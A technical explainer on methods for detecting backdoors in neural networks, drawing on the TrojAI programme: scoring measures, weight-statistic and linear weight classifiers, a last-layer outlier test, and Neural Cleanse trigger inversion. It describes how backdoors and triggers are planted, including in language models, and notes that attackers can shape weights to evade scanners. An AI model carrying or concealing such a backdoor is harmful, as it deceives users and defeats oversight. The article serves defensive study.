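# Choosing between backdoor detection methods for neural networks

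## What a backdoor scanner is given and how it is judged

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the network gives the right outputs on example inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants when the trigger is present is called the target. Many authors write "trojan" instead of "backdoor", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows either word in its glossary entry *trojan*. A scanner is a program that inspects a trained network for backdoors and returns a score or a probability that the network is backdoored. Scanners differ in how they work and what they need, so anyone who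 wants to check a model has to choose between them first.

The best-known example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied some training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in the copies, and changed the label to "speed limit". The trained network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

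In text, a name can also serve as a trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an attack on a sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether a passage is positive or negative. The attack is meant to make the classifier answer "positive" whenever a passage mentions James Bond. The attacker typically adds 1 to 50 training examples, none of which needs to contain the name. One reads "J flows brilliant is great". Searching the training data for the trigger phrase can therefore miss them. A survey by Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, lists other text triggers, including rare strings such as "cf", whole phrases such as "I watched this 3D movie", and a sentence structure or a biblical style.

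A backdoored model can pass an accuracy test on labelled examples not used in training. The network with the yellow-square backdoor scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits and a one-pixel trigger, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. An accuracy test covers only the inputs the tester collected, and the attacker picks a trigger that is rare among them. TrojAI's *Introduction*, part of the software documentation of a US research programme on backdoors, describes this rarity as necessary for a successful attack, because a trigger that appeared in test data would raise suspicion.

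The stop-sign network did show one small trace of the attack. Its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 82.9%, against 88.3% for the network without the backdoor, but its accuracy on warning signs was higher, so average accuracy barely changed. A buyer would have no clean version to compare it with, and would see only that it is a little weak on one class, as many clean networks are.

### What the scanner has to work with

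Someone checking for a backdoor has usually received a finished model without its training data and must decide whether to use it. The model may come from a vendor or a public repository, and an attacker may have altered it during training, in storage or on the way to the user. Adapting the model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish traffic signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on clean signs but only 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

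Which methods are possible depends on what comes with the model.

| What a scanner may have | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The weights | Computing statistics of the parameters, layer by layer |
| The ability to run the model | Observing outputs and, if the weights are there too, internal activations and gradients |
| Clean inputs | Adding candidate triggers to realistic examples and watching whether the output changes |
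| Reference models, known to be clean or backdoored | Training the scanner and choosing the score at which it raises an alarm |
| The base model, the trusted model from which someone fine-tuned (trained further) the suspect one | Subtracting its weights from the suspect model's weights to get the weight difference |
| Computing time | Trying more possible targets, triggers and starting points |

Weight analysis uses only the model's parameters, without running the model. It reduces them to numerical features, such as the average and spread of each layer's weights, and usually relies on reference models to determine which values are suspicious.

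Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a change to the input that makes it produce a chosen output. If one small change works on many inputs, it is probably a reconstruction of a trigger.

Response analysis measures outputs, gradients (how strongly an output reacts to small changes) or activations (the values inside the network) on chosen inputs, without reconstructing a trigger. Such a scanner might measure how much a prediction depends on each word in a sentence and treat unusually heavy dependence on one word as suspicious.

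A scanner that has the base model can also subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and examine the difference. This removes what the two models share and leaves the changes made by fine-tuning, both harmless and harmful.

NIST's *Submission* sets out the rules for entering scanners in the TrojAI tests. In the first four rounds, all on image models, a scanner received the model file, a folder of clean example images for each class and empty disk space. By the tenth round, it could also read the labelled reference models and the dataset as it was before the attackers added their triggers. The scanner had to return the probability that the model was backdoored.

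The third round had a limit of 36 hours for 288 test models, or seven and a half minutes per model, according to Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*. Any method that searches for a separate trigger for every possible target has to limit its computation to finish in that time. A buyer with a single model to check could let the same method run for days, so a poor result under the limit may understate what a slow method can do.

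### How to measure a scanner

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model outputs the target. It was 90.3% for the yellow square. The rate measures the backdoor rather than the scanner, but it matters for detection because a trigger that works only occasionally leaves a scanner less to find.

Testers judge a scanner by running it on many models that they already know to be clean or backdoored. They can then pick a threshold and count every model that scores above it as an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that set off an alarm, and the true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either, so the same scanner can look excellent or useless depending on the threshold.

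AUC (area under the curve) measures a scanner's performance without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across its full range. The area under it equals the chance that the scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Cross-entropy scores the probabilities themselves. If the scanner gives a model the probability *p* of being backdoored, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The final score is the average penalty over all models, and lower is better. A scanner that always answers 0.5 gets 0.693. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.30 if the scanner answers 0.9, 4.61 if it answers 0.99, and infinite if it answers 1.

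AUC and cross-entropy can disagree completely. Suppose a scanner examines four models, two of them clean:

| Model | Truth | Scanner's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| B | clean | 0.94 | 2.81 |
| C | backdoored | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| D | backdoored | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Both backdoored models score above both clean ones, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0. The average cross-entropy is 1.29, nearly twice that of a scanner that always answers 0.5. The false positive rate is 100% with an alarm threshold of 0.5 and zero with a threshold of 0.95. Replacing every score below 0.95 with 0.1 and every score above it with 0.9 still ranks the backdoored models above the clean ones, so the AUC stays at 1.0, but the cross-entropy falls to 0.105. This change only calibrates the scanner, that is, adjusts its scores so that they work as probabilities, without making it better at telling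 the models apart. It also requires knowing that 0.95 is the right cutoff, which has to be learned from reference models that resemble the suspect one.

The same thing happened in TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes early scanners that were often right at a threshold of 0.5 but gave poor probabilities. The teams spent much of their time on calibration, and soon learned to clip their answers away from 0 and 1 to avoid the largest penalties. The organisers eventually made AUC the main measure. In one later malware round, a scanner reached an AUC of 0.72 but had a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. AUC makes sense for comparing methods, but a buyer with one model and one score cannot tell from a good AUC whether 0.94 is a high score.

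Scanners can also overfit the test models. Teams in TrojAI could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and adjust it based on the score, so a scanner could improve on those models without getting better in general. The organisers therefore kept a separate set of holdout models for a final check. For the first round, NIST defined success as a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score a scanner would get by always giving a probability of 0.5. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that five submissions met this target on the test models. Three of them also met it on the holdout models, while the other two scored 0.40 and 0.41. The notice gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.1 for these scores, so gaps of a few hundredths between teams mean little.

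### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence for comparing scanners fairly comes from TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019. Work began in 2020, a second phase followed in 2022, and the final report appeared in January 2026. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four lead contractors, whose teams built the scanners: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. NIST and three other research organisations built the models and ran the tests.

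The programme proceeded in rounds, each with its own kind of model. In all, the testers trained 19,264 models for them, about half with a backdoor. Added up by kind, the counts given by Reese and colleagues come to this:

| Kind of model | Rounds | Years | Models | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 2020–2024 | 6,790 | Naming a traffic sign |
| Single-task text models | 6 | 2021–2023 | 6,882 | Judging sentiment, finding names, answering questions |
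| Object detection | 2 | 2022–2023 | 918 | Drawing boxes around objects in a photograph |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2022–2024 | 2,568 | Recognising malware or botnet traffic |
| Control | 4 | 2023–2024 | 1,912 | Steering an agent to a goal past lava or obstacles |
| Large language models | 3 | 2024 | 194 | Continuing a text or following instructions |

One of the image rounds and one of the language-model rounds tested backdoor removal rather than detection. The rounds also vary greatly in size. The first language-model round had 12 models for training, 12 for testing and no holdout set. If half of the test models had a backdoor, the AUC was based on only 36 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, and ranking a single pair in the wrong order lowered it by almost 0.03. The results on image classifiers are based on far more models.

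The backdoors varied as well. In the first image round, the trigger was a polygon of one colour on a traffic sign, and the testers varied its size and the share of training images that carried it. Later triggers worked only on one class of sign, only in one position or only in one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. A single model could have up to four triggers. Outside image classification, the target behaviour could be an action or a piece of text. One trigger made an object detector miss a particular zebra, and another made an agent walk into the lava it normally avoids. A backdoored language model answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product.

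For each round, the testers released a set of training models labelled as clean or backdoored. The first round had 1,000 of them. Later rounds had fewer, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored model, because the organisers wanted methods that needed few reference models. The test models stayed on a sealed server at NIST. Each team submitted its scanner in a software container, and the server ran it once per model on a virtual machine with no network connection. If the scanner crashed or ran out of time, NIST recorded its answer as 0.5. Teams could not inspect the test models or intervene while the scanner ran, which makes these results more trustworthy than those that a method's inventors report on models they trained themselves.

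Still, the testers used only models with high accuracy (above 99% in the first round), because a network that persistently confuses two classes looks much like a backdoored one. The testers also had trouble with adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a trained network) and natural triggers (input patterns that act like a trigger although nobody planted them). Concern about false positives was one reason NIST moved straight from the second round to the third, for which it had trained the models to resist adversarial examples. Downloaded models have not been selected this way, so a scanner will probably raise more false alarms on them than it did in the tests.

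NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, which describes the first round, lists two test models that were labeled as backdoored although a software bug had left them without a trigger. A scanner that correctly gave each a 0.01 probability of being backdoored would have added about 0.09 to its cross-entropy over the hundred test models. NIST also warns on its *Results* page that a leaderboard score applies to the dataset in question and does not measure a scanner's general quality.

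Test collections differ from real use most in their balance of clean and backdoored models. Equal numbers suit an experiment because they let testers measure both kinds of error with a limited supply of models. Outside the laboratory, backdoored models are presumably rare. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers have not turned up in the wild, and that trying TrojAI methods on models from public repositories exposed no coordinated attack. They add that this does not guarantee safety, and a scanner that misses backdoors in the laboratory would miss them in a repository too. The share of backdoored models does not affect the false positive rate or the AUC, but it does affect the probabilities a scanner should assign. A scanner calibrated on an evenly split collection starts by giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored, which is far too high for an ordinary download. Where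 backdoors are rare, most of its alarms may be false.

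## Detecting a backdoor from the weights alone

Teaching a network to respond to a trigger changes its weights. Weight analysis looks for traces of that change, so it needs no example inputs, list of possible targets or guess about what the trigger looks like. The same program can scan a traffic-sign classifier and a malware detector with little adaptation, although the traces are hard to predict.

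In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, as they might if a small trigger has to cause a large change in the output. They used image classifiers from TrojAI's eleventh round and measured the size of each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weights) by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A threshold on a model's average norm was right only half the time, because the averages for clean and backdoored models overlapped heavily. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified about 64% of unseen models correctly when given each tensor's norm separately. The norms therefore carry some information about the backdoor, but using it requires a combination of layers that would be hard to pick by hand.

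### Statistics for each layer

The most general approach reduces each tensor to a set of summary numbers and lets a classifier work out which of them matter. Reese and colleagues describe a version built by the team from the International Computer Science Institute. Its main features are these:

| Features | Examples | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis | Where the weights lie, how lopsided they are and how many extreme values there are |
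| Norms | Sum of absolute values, Frobenius norm | The overall size of the weights |
| Singular values | The largest few, the rank, the ratio of largest to smallest | How strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions |

The program can compute these statistics once for a whole layer or separately for each channel, a slice of the layer. A change confined to one channel may not show up in the statistics of the whole layer, but working channel by channel produces many more features. To compute singular values for a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, the program must first rearrange the layer's four-dimensional weight tensor into a matrix. Different arrangements give different singular values, so the program must use the same one for every model. The mean and the Frobenius norm do not depend on the arrangement.

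Each reference model then becomes one row of a table, with its statistics in the columns and "clean" or "backdoored" as its label. A random forest or similar classifier learns from this table to estimate the probability that a model is backdoored. To scan a suspect model, the program computes the same statistics and passes them to the classifier.

Scanning is usually quick. The pipeline took 613 seconds to scan all the models in the first malware round and 2,974 seconds for a round of question-answering models. One object detection round took 123,545 seconds, more than 34 hours. For those models, the team extracted many features and computed singular values for many tensors, yet the result was still one of the pipeline's weakest. These times cover only scanning, and a user without reference models also has to train them, which can take far longer.

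### Linear weight classification

Summary statistics discard most of what is in the weights. Huster's team at Peraton Labs asked whether the individual weights would do better, and whether a very simple classifier could use them. The method needs a set of clean and backdoored models with the same architecture, meaning the same layers in the same sizes. It has five steps:

1. Flatten each model, writing all its weights one after another in a fixed order. Each model becomes a long list of numbers, and position *k* in the list always refers to the same place in the network.
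2. Subtract a reference model. If all the models started from one pre-trained network, subtract that network's weights and keep the differences.
3. Normalise by dividing each tensor by its standard deviation.
4. Select the 25 tensors that, taken one at a time, best separate clean from backdoored models in a validation set. Within those tensors, select the 1,000 individual weights that do so best.
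5. Fit a logistic regression to the selected weights.

Logistic regression gives each selected weight *x*ₖ a coefficient *c*ₖ, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *b*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 3 gives 0.95 and a total of −3 gives 0.05. Fitting means choosing the coefficients and the constant *b* to minimize cross-entropy on the reference models, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Huster and colleagues set the strength of this penalty by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the reference models and checking which strength gave the best predictions for them.

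The selection in step 4 matters because a network may have hundreds of millions of weights, while the scanner has only a few dozen models to learn from. For each weight, the program calculates the AUC that a scanner would get by using that weight alone as its score. It ranks the weights by |AUC − 0.5| because a weight that is consistently lower in backdoored models has an AUC near 0 and is as useful as one with an AUC near 1. Choosing tensors first prevents the largest ones from crowding out the rest. A language model's table of word representations may hold 20 million weights, many of which will separate a few dozen models by luck, while a normalisation layer may hold only 64.

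Subtracting a reference model before normalisation can improve detection. On its own, subtraction shifts every model by the same amount, which cannot affect whether a linear classifier can separate two groups. But it changes the effect of normalisation. Without subtraction, the standard deviation of a tensor mostly reflects the pre-trained weights, which are the same in every model. After subtraction, it reflects how far fine-tuning moved the weights, so dividing by it puts lightly and heavily fine-tuned models on the same scale. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 on one object detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 on a question-answering round.

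The method generally needed about 50 reference models for each architecture. TrojAI's ninth round combined three language tasks with three architectures and had only about 23 reference models for each of the nine combinations, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After NIST released the test models, the researchers added them to the training set, bringing the total to about 90 per combination. Every classifier then reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout models, with an average of 0.77. The shortage of reference models therefore caused some of the early weakness, but the task was still not easy with more of them.

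### The order of hidden units

Comparing position *k* across models makes sense only if it has the same role in all of them, and often it does not. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, the first with incoming weights 3 and −1 and the second with 0.5 and 2. Flattened into a list, these weights are 3, −1, 0.5, 2. If the two units swap places and keep their outgoing connections, the network computes the same function, but the list becomes 0.5, 2, 3, −1, with a different weight in every position. A layer with 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ such arrangements, and training from random weights is equally likely to end in any of them.

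Sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest removes the problem. Both versions of the example become −1, 0.5, 2, 3. Position *k* now holds the *k*-th smallest weight in the tensor, which can be compared across models regardless of the order of their units. The sorted list describes the distribution of the tensor's weights in detail, but it doesn't record which connection each weight belongs to.

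Models fine-tuned from one pre-trained network mostly avoid the problem, because they inherit their units in the same order. For them, sorting discards useful information. Huster and colleagues compared both versions on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose networks all started from random weights, and on fine-tuned models from TrojAI's eleventh round:

| Starting point | Architecture and task | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
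|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet, 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | ResNet, 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Vision transformer, German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pre-trained | MobileNet, TrojAI images | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pre-trained | ResNet, TrojAI images | 1.00 | 0.80 |
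| Pre-trained | Vision transformer, TrojAI images | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The resulting rule is to subtract without sorting when the suspect and reference models share a pre-trained starting point, and to sort when they were trained from random weights. The evidence that sorting helps in the second case is stronger than the evidence that it hurts in the first. Sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81 on question-answering models, but the sorted version still reached 0.99 on NIST's own test models for the eleventh round. TrojAI's control models are an exception to the second part of the rule, since they started from random weights and the unsorted version did at least as well on them. Anyone with enough reference models can fit both versions and keep the one that does better on held-out models. If the suspect's origin is unknown, sorting is safer because the unsorted version depends on a shared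 start that may not exist.

Sorting also helped a scanner detect backdoors with an unfamiliar trigger. The researchers trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, leaving some clean and backdooring others with either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger. They fitted the scanner on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. AUCs were between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. When the reference models covered both triggers, 20 of them were enough for an AUC above 0.95. The networks were all small and had the same task, so these results are weak evidence of how well a scanner would work on another kind of model.

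Another way to deal with the order of units is to build a classifier that cannot respond to it. Reese and colleagues describe how a team from SRI International derived one. A general function of three inputs, written out up to its squared terms, has 13 coefficients. If reordering the inputs must never change the result, most of these coefficients have to be equal, and only four free ones remain:

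*f*(*x*) = *a* + *b* Σ*x*ᵢ + *c* Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d* (Σ*x*ᵢ)²

The team built neural networks from sums of this kind and used them to read the weights of other networks. On models that detect malware in PDF files, the version that read the raw weights had an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for one that read only histograms. But the raw-weight version needed too much memory to process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes. Ordinary layer statistics, which take little compute and mostly don't depend on order, reached an AUC of 0.99 on the same round.

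### A test of the last layer without labelled models

One form of weight analysis needs no reference models. It applies to classifiers and uses only the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. The network scores a class by multiplying each value from the previous layer by the matching weight in that class's row and adding the results. In many networks, the previous layer ends in ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the final layer receives no negative values.

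Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what a backdoor should do to these rows. Each training example changes the row *w*ᵢ of class *i* as follows:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + η (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) *z*

Here *z* is the vector of values from the previous layer, η is the step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example has label *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the network's predicted probability for class *i*. The bracket is positive only for examples with label *i*, so the row of an ordinary class grows in response to its own images and shrinks in response to all others. To make a trigger work on any input, an attacker adds it to images from every class and labels them as the target class. The target's row then grows in response to features from the whole dataset, so its weights should have an unusually high sum.

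Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample, can check for this. It divides the gap between the largest value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Suppose a classifier has five classes whose weights add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0:

*Q* = (3.0 − 1.3) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85

For five values, the critical value is 0.642 at 90% confidence, 0.710 at 95% and 0.821 at 99%. The fifth class is an outlier even at 99%, so the test flags the model, with that class as the likely target. If the highest sum had been 1.5, *Q* would have been 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the test would not have flagged the model. Fields's team used the average weight of each row instead of the sum, which gives the same *Q* because all rows have the same length.

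The published critical values assume that the sums for clean classes follow a normal distribution. If labelled models are available, they allow a better choice of threshold. On TrojAI image classifiers with polygon triggers, Fields and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo filters used as triggers were harder to detect. In the paper's table of error rates, a threshold with 9% false alarms missed 16% of these models, although the paper's text gives the miss rate as 2%. *Q* tended to be higher when the attackers had poisoned more of the training data. In one model that estimated people's ages, the attack raised the average weight in the target's row, but that average had started so low that the row still did not stand out.

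Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in a much larger retest, reported in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. They ran the last-layer test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, with several architectures and ten kinds of attack. The test caught 64% of the backdoored models and falsely flagged 11% of the clean ones, even though the researchers had used labelled models to choose the best threshold for each architecture and dataset. It caught every backdoored GoogLeNet trained on traffic signs without a false alarm, but on handwritten digits it caught 15% of the backdoored models and flagged 45% of the clean ones.

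The explanation lies in what the last layer has to achieve. Let *f* be the values that a clean image produces in the previous layer, and δ the change that the trigger makes to them. For the target *t* to beat every other class *j* by a margin Δ, the network needs

(*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ)·*f* + (*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ)·δ + (*b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ) ≥ Δ

where *b* is the constant, or bias, that the layer adds to each class's score. Raising all the weights in the target's row is one way to satisfy this. Training can also raise the target's bias, or shift weight within the row towards the features that the trigger activates. If a row changes from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 1, 1), its response to the first feature doubles while its sum stays the same. The researchers found both patterns in real models. In one ResNet whose trigger was an image blended faintly into the input, the target had the largest bias of all classes but an unremarkable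 average weight.

Yu and colleagues therefore built a scanner that calculates 62 indicators from the last layer, including each row's spread, norm, bias and angle to the other rows. It caught 97% of the backdoored models with a 1% false alarm rate, which rose to 4% on a larger collection that included 382 clean models. The scanner lacks the main advantage of the original test, because choosing its indicators and thresholds required 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. Leaving half of the attack types out of that set made little difference, which suggests that the indicators are not tied to particular triggers.

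They also ran the scanner on batches of models with the same architecture and task, most of them clean, and flagged those whose scores differed most from the others'. With three backdoored models in each batch, it found 51 of 54 and raised no false alarms on 382 clean models. A model repository could use this approach, but a buyer with one model could not, because it requires a batch to compare. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, proposes a similar detector for face recognition. It learns the normal distribution of weights from clean models and treats outliers as suspect, so the user doesn't have to make backdoored examples.

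All these last-layer methods are very fast. Yu's team measured 0.23 milliseconds per model for the Q test and about 1 millisecond for the 62-indicator scanner in its fastest configuration, excluding the time to load the model. In the same comparison, Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger inversion method, needed more than an hour per traffic-sign model.

With only two classes, the gap between the largest and second-largest values is the whole range, so *Q* is always 1 and the test is useless for a classifier that only separates malware from harmless files. The test can also miss backdoors in a model with two target classes, because their sums may be close together. For example, sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.9 and 3.0 give a *Q* of only 0.05, although the last two classes clearly stand apart from the rest.

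### Spare capacity

A backdoor is probably harder to detect from the weights when the network has more spare capacity. If a task uses nearly all of a network's capacity, a backdoor has to alter weights that the task relies on, and the alterations are large compared with the normal differences between clean models. A network much larger than its task needs has many weights that barely affect its accuracy, and training can spread the backdoor across them. Suppose the trigger has to raise a score by 10 and each weight acts on an input of 1. If the change is split equally among ten weights, each rises by 1, which is easy to notice, but if it is split among ten thousand, each rises by only 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from the differences between any two training runs.

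A network can have far more capacity than it uses. Reese and colleagues report a calculation for one early layer of ResNet-101, an image classifier. The calculation counts only whether each of the layer's 64 channels is on or off, and it gives every position in 2,500 images per class its own pattern. The layer has enough patterns for about two trillion classes, while the model had 17. This is a theoretical ceiling, since a trained network could never use all those patterns.

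To test the argument, the International Computer Science Institute team applied its statistics pipeline to models of different sizes, keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed. Detection accuracy fell as the models grew, but the team was cautious about the cause. Larger models produce more features, and a classifier with more features needs more reference models to avoid learning accidental patterns, so accuracy could fall even if the backdoors were equally visible. The models also differed in design, and ResNet-like networks may show backdoors more clearly than VGG-like ones (VGG is an older family of image networks). An experiment that varied only the width of a single architecture and kept the number of features fixed would separate these explanations better.

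Other evidence is mixed. In the ninth TrojAI round, Huster and colleagues found question-answering backdoors easier to detect in DistilBERT and ELECTRA than in the more complex RoBERTa, as the argument predicts. Yu and colleagues found the opposite with their last-layer scanner. On CIFAR-10, it caught every backdoored ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet but only 66% of the backdoored models with a small six-layer design. They suggest that the backdoor required broader changes to the small networks' earlier layers and could spread across their several final layers. A scanner that examines only the last layer will miss such changes even when a network has little spare capacity.

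NIST researchers studied the question with simulations that run in a web browser. Their networks had six hidden layers of eight units and sorted coloured dots into two classes. For each dot, the researchers recorded which units in a layer were active, then measured how far the layer was from using all its possible patterns equally. They expected a backdoored network to leave less of its capacity unused for the class that contained the trigger. With two simple triggers it did, by at least 0.454 on their scale, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the trigger. However, retraining a network from a different random start changed the measure by about 0.46, so the smallest of these effects was no larger than the noise. On a harder spiral pattern, which left less capacity unused, the difference almost disappeared. By the capacity argument, the difference should have been clearer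 there, although that trigger was also more complicated, with four separate regions in both classes.

The same chapter applies a related measure to four full-sized ResNet-101 models, three backdoored and one clean. Some early layers in the backdoored models showed levels of use that were absent from the clean one, but one clean model is not enough to show how much clean models normally vary. Both studies are relevant to the capacity argument, but they run the network on inputs, so neither analyzes the weights alone. The measurement took about 24 minutes per ResNet and up to 140 gigabytes of memory, so it lacks the speed advantage of reading only the weights.

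If the capacity argument is right, a defender benefits from using a model no larger than the task requires. Huster and colleagues suggest this as an untested precaution. It does little for someone who has to use a large general-purpose model, and if weight analysis finds no backdoor in such a model, that is weak evidence that the model is clean.

### Reference models and proof

Apart from the last-layer test, these methods depend on reference models, which must resemble the suspect model in architecture, training and, to some extent, type of backdoor. The linear method did very well on most TrojAI rounds but no better than chance on an object detection round whose test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models. For an unusual architecture, a user may have to train dozens of clean and backdoored models to check one downloaded model. This requirement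 also applies to language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a detector for adapters, small sets of added weights used in fine-tuning, that needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored examples for each base model.

Harmless processing can also cause scanning errors. Developers often compress models by deleting small weights or storing the rest with fewer digits, and Reese and colleagues note that this can produce patterns that look like traces of a backdoor or hide real ones. An attacker who knows how the scanner works can also train the model so that its weights look normal, though this sometimes makes the model less accurate.

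A high score does not reveal the trigger, so the user cannot confirm the backdoor by adding the trigger to an input and watching the model misbehave. Only the last-layer methods identify a likely target. A vendor accused of selling a backdoored model could reply that its training was merely unusual, and the score alone could not show whether that was true. Weight analysis is therefore most useful as a quick first check to select models for a slower trigger search.

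## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that forces a model to a chosen output. Unlike weight analysis, it can give the user a likely trigger to try on new inputs. The search usually needs only a handful of clean inputs per class and few reference models, but it is much slower than weight analysis and has to assume something about the trigger's form.

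### Neural Cleanse

Most methods of this kind descend from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a scanner for image classifiers. It relies on the shortcut that a backdoor gives the network. Making a network classify images from all other classes as class A normally takes a large change to the images, but if class A is the target of a 16-pixel trigger, changing those 16 pixels is enough. *Neural Cleanse* therefore looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign clean images to each class, and flags a class as a likely target if the change it needs is unusually small.

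The program describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds colours, and the mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. A pixel with the value *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) *x* + *m* Δ

If a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern is 0 and the mask is 0.25, the new brightness is 150. A real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, so its mask contains only zeros and ones. Allowing values in between lets the program improve the mask by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that most reduces a penalty. For each class *t*, the penalty is

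ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ Σ*m*

averaged over the clean images. Here *f* is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network confidently answers *t*. The second term is the size of the mask, the sum of all its entries. The number λ balances the two aims. If it is too high, the trigger shrinks until it stops working, and if it is too low, the trigger spreads over the picture. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class *t*.

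The result is one mask size per class. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 107, 110 and 112. The median is 101. The distances from it are 81, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, and their median, the median absolute deviation, is 6. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the first class is then

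81 / (1.4826 × 6) ≈ 9.1

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so it flags the class with the tiny mask. The next smallest mask, 90, has an index of only 1.2. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the tiny mask inflates it to about 27, which puts that mask only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six backdoored image classifiers and six clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. However, the cut-off applies to each class separately, so a model with many classes can produce many false tags. In a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the program tagged the real target and 23 other classes.

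The recovered trigger can look different from the planted one. In a model that reads handwritten digits, the attackers had planted a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a mask of size 12 in the same corner. In a face recognition model with a different kind of attack, the planted square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 311 and lay elsewhere in the image. Both patterns activated the backdoor, but the one the search found was smaller.

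Because of this difference, a user who tests a repair only with the recovered trigger could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. When Wang and colleagues disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer of that face model, starting with those that reacted most to the recovered trigger, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining was more reliable. They added the recovered trigger to some training images, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass. The planted trigger then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time in any of the six models.

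### Models with many classes

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. Stopping every search early, then finishing only the searches for the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones for comparison, reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

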